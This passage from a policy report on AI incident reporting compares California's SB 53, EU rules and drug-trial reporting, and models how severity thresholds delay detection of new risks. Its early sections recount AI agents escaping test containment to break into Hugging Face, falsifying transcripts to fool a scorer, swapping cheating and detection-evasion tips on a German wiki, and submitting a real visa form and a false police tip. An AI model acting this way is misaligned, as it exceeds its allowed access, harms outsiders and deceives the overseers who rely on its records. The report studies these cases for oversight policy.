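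OpenAI would have better arguments on the other conditions. One is that the deception must be against the developer. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcript, for instance by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsification was all small in scale, and in the cases they saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI could argue that this is cheating on an exam, not subverting "controls or monitoring". But the scorer and the transcripts both belong to OpenAI, and a false transcript misleads whoever reads it later.

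The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and this is the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as routes to catastrophe. But the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and OpenAI has since deactivated the research model that caused most of the damage. The break-in is what alarmed people, but under the act the deception must show the greater risk, and a few falsified commands are weak evidence of that.

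Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though not because the break-in happened during a test. The conclusion was also an early one, since Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified transcripts 16 days after the hearing. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, the report was due by 3 August, when OpenAI had the transcripts but the state did not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

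State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in if Governor Newsom had signed it. He is probably right, because SB 1047 listed both agents acting in ways no user had requested and failures of technical controls, without requiring injury or deception. Both happened in the break-in. Each still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed under either bill. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in within two days of the alert. The deadline would have mattered more in late May, if anyone had recognised the first escape to the internet as an incident.

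OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but that does not establish that it had to. The EU code of practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit. However, Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, appears to have been on the market by July, but the research model that led the attack was not. The exclusion might therefore cover some of the agents and not others, which would be odd because they were working together. It is also unclear whether a test meant to stay isolated becomes a test "in real-world conditions" when the agents escape.

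### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment online. In one incident, according to dpa (2026), a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

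Anthropic considered these incidents closer to a failure of its testing arrangements than of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, but it should not exempt an incident from reporting. The three organisations suffered a break-in either way, and Anthropic would need an investigation to distinguish the two explanations. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, treats the faulty setup as part of the system's malfunction.

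On 4 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described another case, in which AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers. The agents used it to swap ways of cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. They linked the edits to OpenAI through the agents' usernames, the source of the traffic and later visits to the site by OpenAI employees.

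Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI replied that it could not respond to findings it had not seen, and that the activity in Germany had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Later that month OpenAI published six reports of behaviour it called "unexpected or concerning", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

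In October, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip that prompted the White House's demand for incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this 20 times across May and August. The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and officers never received it.

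| Event | When it happened | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic's models access three organisations | April to July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Agents take over German wiki | From May | Outside researchers in August; OpenAI earlier, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September |
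| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in September | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in September | 9 October |

None of these events clearly required a report in California. The German wiki comes closest, because the agents there were discussing how to hide from OpenAI, though a developer could again dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. All of the events affected outsiders, and two were discovered only because Hugging Face and the independent researchers were looking. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the police tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have made it look sooner.

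Requiring companies to look for adverse events would be more reasonable for tests than for ordinary use, because a company that runs a test can keep the full record. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs in little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement.

When outsiders run the tests, it is less clear who should report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents in 10 runs had taken unapproved action against real people and organisations on the live internet, KRDO reports. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. According to Liu and Gold, one of Anthropic's models used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, and the institute said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person. This deception would not meet California's deception clause, which covers only deception of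 the model's developer. The developer might not know about the event unless the institute told it.

### Expected and unexpected results in clinical trials

Drug companies have long had to report what goes wrong while they are still testing a product. Under section 312.32 of the US drug regulations, the company running a clinical trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected, or within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. "Suspected" means there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction. "Unexpected" means the reaction is missing from the brochure the company gives investigators, or is more specific or severe than the brochure describes. The company must also warn every investigator taking part, including those at other hospitals.

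Like SB 53's exclusion for evaluations, the regulation addresses the problem of reporting bad outcomes that a test is designed to measure. If a company is testing whether a heart drug prevents deaths, it expects some patients in the trial to die, and reporting each death within days would tell the FDA little. The company therefore reports those deaths as its trial plan specifies. But if a patient dies of a severe allergic reaction to the drug, the company must report that death promptly.

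Applied to AI, this approach would exempt only the result that a test was designed to measure. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher testing an early Mythos model from Anthropic asked it to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. The model did so, and then, without being asked, built a further route to the wider internet. The escape would be exempt because it was what the test was measuring. The extra step resembles the allergic reaction and would be reportable if serious enough.

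The same distinction helps with misbehaviour that stays inside a test. Agents cheat on tests often, but OpenAI says most of the cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and these don't each need a government report. The note that an agent left in the package service on 12 May was also harmless in itself. By 26 May, though, an agent had crossed a barrier that OpenAI was relying on to contain the test, which was a safeguard failure whether or not anyone outside noticed. The federal practices published in October are consistent with this. As Hoefer points out, an event also qualifies as a near miss under those practices if it only created a foreseeable or imminent risk that an agent would breach its operator's controls.

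The comparison with drug trials is weaker in other ways. A company needs permission to start a trial, so the FDA already has the trial plan and the brochure and can check whether a reaction was unexpected. AI developers do not file plans for their tests. After a surprise, a developer could say it had expected the behaviour, and an agency could not easily prove otherwise unless the developer had written down its expectations first. Patients also consent to a trial and have doctors watching them. Hugging Face had neither protection, so the case for reporting effects on outsiders is stronger than the comparison suggests.

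### Dangerous capabilities

A capability finding does not fit easily into a system built around events. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models were unusually easy to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), this included knowingly giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The company found this by writing new tests and running them on models it had already built, so there was no incident to describe or put a date on.

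Sometimes a developer finds only that it has become less confident in a model's safety. WDBO reports that Anthropic has said it can no longer give the assurance it gave for earlier models about their ability to help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic now restricts a wide range of biological questions in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. This loss of confidence is important for a government to know about, but there was probably no particular day on which the assurance became false, so a 15-day deadline would have no obvious start date.

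Drug regulation does treat some findings about hazards as reportable. A company running a trial has the same 15 days to tell the FDA about laboratory or animal results that suggest a significant risk to people, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer. An AI equivalent could start the reporting deadline when a model crosses a danger threshold. SB 53 already requires large developers to define such thresholds in their published safety frameworks. But developers choose the thresholds themselves, and having to report each crossing would give them a reason to set the thresholds high.

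California instead relies on two kinds of scheduled report. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove details for reasons such as public safety. This requirement works reasonably well for a model that is about to be released. It would not necessarily cover what a new test reveals about an older model, as happened with Opus 4.5. It also doesn't apply to models that are never released, like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

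For such models, large developers send the emergency office periodic summaries of risk from internal use. In principle, these summaries could have warned California. A developer that reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent one around 30 June. By then, agents at OpenAI had built a message board and reached the internet, and 11 days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. But a summary can include only what the people assessing the risk know about, and the people responsible for the security response had not heard about the board. SB 53 also does not define "internal use", so a developer might argue that testing a model is different from using it. The better reading is that testing counts, since the act requires developers to manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

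Governments can also learn about capabilities by testing models themselves. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking ability and worked with the US government to test Fable 5 before releasing it in June, the Miami Herald reported, citing a person close to the company. Officials who take part in a test learn more than they would from a summary. But this testing depends on the company's cooperation and covers only the models it chooses to submit.

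Another route is to do what security researchers do with software flaws, which is to tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents had found in the package service. The practice suits a defect that one company can repair. A jailbreak may be harder to fix completely, and a dangerous capability is not a defect in the usual sense, because the skill at finding software flaws that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to defenders.

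### Would reporting discourage hard tests?

A developer that tests its models rigorously will find more problems than one that doesn't, so a reporting duty could punish the more careful company. Anthropic made a related point after its July disclosure. PBS quotes it as saying that companies test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". When OpenAI later ran its models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A company that wanted fewer reportable events could run all its tests that way, but it would then know much less about what a thief could do with the model without the safeguards.

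The US government also reacted harshly to a recent finding. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a possible jailbreak in one of Anthropic's newest models. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might now be less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more models to themselves (Fortune, 2026).

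Companies did keep disclosing after that. Anthropic published its accounts in July and October, and OpenAI in July, August and September. This is only somewhat reassuring, because most of those events had affected outsiders, who might have revealed them anyway. Companies can much more easily keep quiet about a finding that exists only in their own test results, and the June episode gave them a reason to do so.

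How much a reporting duty discourages testing depends on what triggers it. If developers had to report every alarming score, they could file fewer reports by running fewer hard tests. With a duty that covers only tests that affect outsiders or break containment, they can also file fewer reports by containing the tests properly. OpenAI found afterwards that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A duty to report escapes gives companies a reason to install that monitoring before a test and little reason to make the test easier.

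Reports can also spread dangerous knowledge. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be useful to someone who wanted to make one, and an emergency office that stored many such accounts would be an attractive target for hackers. SB 53 keeps the reports out of public records requests, allows only staff with a specific need to know to see those about internal use, and requires officials to consider security before passing any report on. Developers can also leave out the most dangerous details. To decide whether to act, an agency needs to know roughly what a model can do, how confident the developer is, who has access and which safeguards are in place, but it rarely needs the actual instructions for, say, making a pathogen. When a test reveals a flaw in another company's software, the developer can tell that company first and give the agency the details once the flaw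 is fixed. These precautions would not remove the danger entirely, since a rival or criminal who learns only that a model can do something may decide it is worth trying.

The case for early warning is that by late May, weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had already seen agents communicating secretly and reaching the internet. A duty to report might have changed little outside the company, because California's emergency office had no obvious way to intervene in a test. It might have mattered more inside the company, where someone would have had to decide whether the events were reportable and therefore consider what they meant. But the staff who handled the alert on 27 June did look into it, and they let the evaluation continue.

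The benefit to other developers is easier to show. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Anthropic found its own three incidents, the earliest from April, only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. If OpenAI had shared what it saw in May, Anthropic might have started searching in June, perhaps before its models had broken into all three organisations.

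## What does a high severity threshold do to the detection of new risks?

Severity perhaps affects the number of reports an agency receives more directly than the other three choices in a definition. The US state laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the EU and drug regulators set the threshold at one. An agency that hears about fewer events takes longer to notice a new risk, and simple statistics give a rough estimate of the added delay.

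### How analysts find a signal

Analysts compare the number of reports they receive with the number they would expect if nothing had changed. If an agency usually gets 10 reports a month about chatbots giving wrong doses and gets 25 in March, it should find out why. The explanation may be harmless. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists ordinary reasons for a jump in reports about a drug, including a recent launch, publicity about an unfounded scare and duplicate reports.

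Analysts can avoid some of these problems by checking whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Reports of dosing errors | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 1,940 | 2,000 |

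PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (30/200) / (60/2,000) = 0.15 / 0.03 = 5

Dosing errors make up 15% of the reports about Model A but only 3% of those about other models, a ratio of 5. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* also gives a formula for the expected count, which multiplies the number of reports about the product by the share of all reports that concern the harm. For dosing errors with Model A, the expected count is 200 × 90/2,200, or about 8, and the agency received 30. Both comparisons give reviewers a reason to read those 30 reports closely, though neither proves that Model A caused any injuries.

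A few reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts often look at the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval and investigate if it is above 1. In the example, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 3.3. Suppose a stricter severity threshold leaves only one dosing error among six reports about Model A, and two among 60 reports about the other models. The ratio is still 5, but the interval now starts at about 0.5, so the agency has no statistical reason to investigate. A high severity threshold removes reports from all four cells of the table, including the reports that analysts need for comparison.

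Screening of this kind has helped drug regulators. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes a study that applied the PRR to old reports to see whether it would have revealed safety problems sooner than regulators did. According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, it would have done so in about 54% of cases.

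The method assumes that the comparison group contains many different products, most of which don't cause the harm in question. That may not hold for frontier models, because a few companies build them in similar ways. If every model gave wrong doses equally often, each model's ratio would be close to 1, and the problem could be detected only from the total number of reports.

Analysts also have to decide how high a ratio must be before they investigate. The European Medicines Agency warns that a low statistical threshold can produce more signals than reviewers can handle, while a high one can delay or prevent detection. An agency can change a statistical threshold later and rerun the analysis on the same reports, but if it lowers the severity threshold, it can't recover past events that nobody had to report.

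### From 15 days to 14 years

Suppose that AI models contribute to 200 events a year with at least one casualty, meaning someone killed or seriously injured. Nobody knows the real number, so this one is invented. Suppose also that the share of these events with at least T casualties is T^-1.5. Then about 3% of the events would have 10 or more casualties, and about 0.28% would have 50 or more.

If developers report only events with at least 50 casualties, the agency can expect 200 × 50^-1.5, or about 0.57 reports a year. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year with no reports is e^-0.57, or about 57%. (That the two numbers look alike is a coincidence.)

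Suppose that events of every size become twice as common. The agency wants a test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects a doubling 80% of the time. It knows the old rate and counts reports over some period. Let m be the number of reports it would have expected in that period at the old rate.

- At the old rate, the count averages m with a standard deviation of √m. To keep false alarms to 5%, the agency sets its alarm at m + 1.645√m.
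- At the doubled rate, the count averages 2m with a standard deviation of √(2m). To catch the doubling 80% of the time, the alarm can be no higher than 2m − 0.842√(2m).
- Setting these equal gives √m = 1.645 + 0.842√2 = 2.84, so m is about 8.

The agency therefore has to wait until it would normally have received about eight reports. That takes 15 days at 200 reports a year and 14 years at 0.57 reports a year.

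| Casualties needed for a report | Expected reports a year | Chance of a year with none | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Almost zero | 15 days |
| 5 | 18 | Almost zero | 5 months |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.2% | 15 months |
| 50 | 0.57 | 57% | 14 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 40 years |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. If the share of events falls more slowly with severity, as T^-1, the agency can expect four reports a year at a threshold of 50 and will detect a doubling in about two years. If it falls faster, as T^-2, detection takes about a century. With the original rate of decline but 2,000 events a year instead of 200, detection takes 17 months. Under the original assumptions, a tenfold rise would take about six months to detect at a threshold of 50.

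Other assumptions make the calculation optimistic. The normal approximation is rough for such small numbers, and an exact calculation raises the 14 years to about 16. A new agency also wouldn't know the old rate, and if it had to estimate that rate from an earlier period of the same length, it would need more than 30 years of reports from before the change and as many from after it. The 15-day figure for a threshold of one also leaves out reporting delays, and developers in California have 15 days to file.

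AI failures are also not always independent. A faulty update could injure 30 people in a week, and the agency's test would count them as 30 separate signs that AI had become more dangerous in general. The alarm would still be useful, since the agency would want to know about the update, but it would point to the wrong cause.

A low threshold has the greatest advantage if events of every size double in frequency together. If only events with 50 or more casualties became twice as common, the total would rise from 200 to about 200.6, a change too small to notice. An agency with a low threshold should therefore record the severity of each event and track the worst ones separately.

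The ratio between detection times at different thresholds is more reliable than the times themselves. If the share of events above severity T falls as T^-1.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 50 makes detection take about 350 times longer with the same test, regardless of the total number of events. If the share falls more slowly, as T^-1, detection still takes 50 times longer.

### A year without reports

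A risk may not be low even if an agency receives no reports of it in a year. Surgeons face the same uncertainty when an operation has gone well every time. For them, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple check often called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a true death rate of 1%.

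The same reasoning applies to events over time. If the true rate is r events a year, the chance of a year with none is e^-r, which falls to 5% when r is about 3. So a year without reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about three events a year.

In the invented example, three events a year with at least 50 casualties would correspond to about 1,060 events with at least one casualty, more than five times the assumed number. A year with no reports at a threshold of 50 would therefore be very weak evidence about smaller harms. The same would be true of California's first annual summary if it contains no catastrophes.

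The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's rate, and the true rate is probably lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because combining several of these limits compounds the overestimate, which can distort comparisons between risks. Drug regulators nevertheless prefer the rule of three to a frequency calculated from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

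How much a lack of reports proves also depends on who was looking. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which no one reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglaries must be rare, but if only 10% did, there could have been many. When a study reports that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For most harms from AI models, nobody can yet answer these questions well.

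### Most drug reactions go unreported

Even a mandatory system receives only some of the reports it should. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many were reported to an official system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

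The evidence is mixed on whether people report severe drug reactions much more reliably than mild ones. If they did, an agency could lose less by collecting only the severe ones. In five of the general-practice studies, the median share unreported was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five of the hospital studies, however, the median was still 95% for more serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, had been reported. By contrast, an Australian hospital reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

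Serious events can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. Swiss health workers must report serious drug reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studied four Swiss hospitals that together had filed an average of 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. They searched the diagnosis codes of about 23,500 admissions in the second half of 2023 for signs of a drug reaction, then read 814 of the flagged records, stopping when they had confirmed 200 cases. They estimated that the four hospitals admit roughly 500 patients a year because of drug reactions. Screening a record took a median of one minute, and reporting a confirmed case took eight.

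Unlike busy doctors, AI developers have compliance staff and can search their logs automatically. But they can rarely tell from a log whether anyone was hurt, and they have more to lose from a report than a doctor who prescribed a drug that another company made. The drug figures therefore suggest that many reports will be missing, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Even when developers report few events, a low threshold can reveal a new risk much sooner than a high one. If developers reported only 6% of the 200 annual events in the invented example, the agency would receive 12 reports a year and could detect a doubling in about eight months. With a threshold of 50 casualties and perfect reporting, it would need 14 years. The agency can rely on partial reports only if developers report a steady share of events. If publicity about a lawsuit raised that share from 6% to 12%, the number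 of reports would double even though nothing had become more dangerous.

When most events go unreported, a lack of reports is also weaker evidence that few events occurred. At a reporting rate of 6%, a year with no reports is compatible with up to 50 events.

### Missing usage figures

Reports of harm from a model can rise from 100 to 150 a year while its use doubles, so an agency needs usage figures to tell whether the model has become more dangerous.

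Drug companies can at least count what they sell. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) calculated how many reactions were reported per 10,000 daily doses of two eye medicines on the market. They compared this with the rate in a study that actively followed patients to estimate how many reactions went unreported. Sales are an imperfect guide to use, because not everyone who buys a drug takes it. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* notes that voluntary reports can't provide a true rate, since nobody knows how many patients took the drug or how many had the reaction.

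AI models have no obvious equivalent of a daily dose. A developer could count users, conversations, words or hours of agent work, and each would produce a different rate. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite two figures that illustrate the problem. OpenAI said in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. OpenAI counted people, Anthropic counted conversations, and they measured different things, so neither an agency nor a customer can use these figures to tell which product is safer.

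For some uses, even the developer can't work out the rate. In the pharmacy case, the developer can count the requests that arrive from the chain's website but not the customers behind them. With an open-weight model, it can't even count the requests. Gailmard and colleagues borrow the phrase "data vacuum" for the general lack of information about how people use AI.

The PRR partly avoids the problem because it compares reports with other reports and so needs no usage figures. It can show that dosing errors are unusually prominent among the complaints about Model A, but not whether they affect one customer in a thousand or one in ten million. It can also mislead if customers use Model A mainly for medical questions and its rivals mainly for coding. An agency would need usage figures for each kind of task to correct for that.

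### Adding up repeated failures

A severity threshold hinders the detection of new risks less if a company has to add together failures that have the same cause. The EU requires this of banks and other financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when a firm must report a computer failure as a major incident. In general, the failure must affect critical services and pass at least two further thresholds. These include affecting more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, and lasting longer than 24 hours.

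Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

The European Commission explains that repeated small incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month.

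Suppose a software bug locks 60,000 of a bank's two million clients out of their accounts for 26 hours. The incident passes the threshold for duration but not the one for clients, so if it passes no others, the bank doesn't have to report it as major. Three months later the same bug locks out another 60,000. The total is now 120,000, and the bank has to report the two incidents as one. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) applies almost the same rule to cybersecurity incidents in other industries.

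The state laws on frontier models have no such rule for catastrophic risk, so sixty pharmacy customers injured by the same bad advice over a year would not count together. Adding them up would take the total past 50, but under a six-month limit the agency might count only about thirty at a time. Drafters would probably need a longer period for a fault that injures people slowly.

A bank can also see all its own failures, while the pharmacy injuries may be spread across thirty companies that don't know about each other's cases. Only the developer or an agency could connect the cases, and only if it had heard about them individually. An aggregation rule therefore works only if someone records events below the threshold, even if nobody has to report them one by one.

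It is also harder to decide whether two AI failures have the same cause. A category such as "the model made something up" would cover a large share of all complaints, while one as narrow as "the model confused these two brands of cold remedy" would split one fault into hundreds. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents by whether they share a technical cause, a capability of the model or a context of use, with a different time limit for each. The European Medicines Agency handles a similar problem with drugs by treating two medical terms as synonyms if the person reporting a single case couldn't reasonably be expected to choose between them. An AI agency could do the same with causes, combining reports that look alike to a pharmacist and separating them later if the developer's investigation finds different faults.

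Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The answer probably depends on the purpose of the count. To judge severity, an agency should add up everyone the fault has harmed. To judge whether AI failures in general are becoming more common, it should count the fault once, or a single bad update will look like a trend. The agency can count either way if each report includes the number of people harmed and an identifier for the suspected cause.

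### Harm that is small for each person

Some harms would stay below a casualty threshold even if they were added together. If a shopping agent overcharges 10 million people by $20 each, they lose $200 million in total, well below the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, and nobody is injured. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that psychologically harms many of the 10,000 people it affects but doesn't reach either threshold.

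Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of escalation criteria would catch such cases. These are rules for deciding which incidents to pass up to a higher authority for an international response. Their framework has eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. They used it to classify ten cases, and marked five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

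The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It worked less well for the sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate. The case qualified only because the framework allowed the researchers to assess the images together. Even then, it did not reach level 4 in any category of harm by the scale's numerical definitions, and the framework had no way to combine scores across categories. So the decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on judgement. The researchers chose the cases and applied their own framework, so the test is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that the framework works.

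Gomez and colleagues argue that some widespread harms are "standing conditions" rather than incidents, meaning low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a likely example. If an agency escalated such a harm whenever it was present, it would be escalating constantly. They propose setting a normal level and a tolerance around it, and requiring a report when the level moves outside that range. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

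With enough users, such monitoring could detect small changes. If the share of ChatGPT's weekly users with signs of a mental health crisis rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, more than 200,000 additional people would show those signs, assuming the same number of users as in 2025. That rise would be far too large to be chance, but a change in how OpenAI detects the signs could also cause it. Gomez and colleagues therefore want standard definitions of each harm first, then continuous measurement, and then tolerances. Otherwise, each developer would in effect choose its own normal level.

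Deaths are more serious but harder to monitor. Suppose the companion app raises suicide risk among its 10 million users by 5%, adding 70 deaths to the 1,400 expected in a normal year. That is more than the 50 casualties in the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the deaths would occur one at a time, and nobody could tell which of the 1,470 the app had caused. Even an agency with perfect records would detect the rise within a year only about 59% of the time, using the same 5% test. No agency has those records, because compiling them would require matching the app's accounts with death certificates.

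### The case for a high threshold

If an AI system contributes to the deaths of 50 people at once, the government needs to know within hours, and no statistical test is necessary. A high threshold makes the duty to report clear and keeps officials' attention on the worst events. It also spares developers and agencies from handling many reports of less severe events.

Like California's advisers, Gailmard and colleagues favour starting with a narrow list of severe events. They add that starting small lets an agency learn to handle reports before it asks for more, as the FDA did with its Sentinel system, which began with narrow criteria and expanded later. Wei and Heim found that national reporting systems in other industries tend to concentrate on severe incidents and those that point to greater risks, while local and industry systems can handle smaller ones.

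These are good reasons for a narrow definition, but they don't require a threshold of 50 casualties. Gailmard and colleagues want developers to report severe events first, including failures in safety-critical uses, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches, and they set no minimum number of victims. Drug regulators also concentrate on serious events, and they count a single patient's hospital stay as one.

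An agency can also limit reports by type of event. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for more cases would leave officials less time to stop an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar short list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. They argue that these events leave little time to act and are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and that nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences.

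A threshold of 50 casualties is therefore reasonable for deciding which events need an emergency response, but it is a poor way to collect the reports that an agency hopes to learn from. In the invented example, after 14 years at the old rate, the agency would have about eight reports, each describing an event that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people.

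## How many reports can developers and agencies handle?

A low severity threshold gives an agency more to learn from, but a popular chatbot could generate a huge number of reports, and someone has to find the incidents, write the reports and read them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

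### From 62 million reports to 20

If OpenAI had to report each of those people every week, it would file about 62 million reports a year, roughly ten times as many as the FDA has been handling for everything it regulates. In the Swiss hospital study, reporting a confirmed drug reaction took eight minutes. At that speed, OpenAI would need 4,000 full-time staff to write the reports, and an agency that spent one minute on each would need 500 people to read them.

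Many of the reports would also be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million real cases a week and 4 million false ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

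Most of the correct reports would reveal no fault in the model either. ChatGPT has not harmed someone in distress by giving them a kind reply and a helpline number. A narrower rule could cover only conversations where the model replied badly. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies as 91% compliant with its standards on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. If it were 1%, OpenAI would file about 620,000 reports a year. But the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so OpenAI and an agency would often disagree about which replies were bad.

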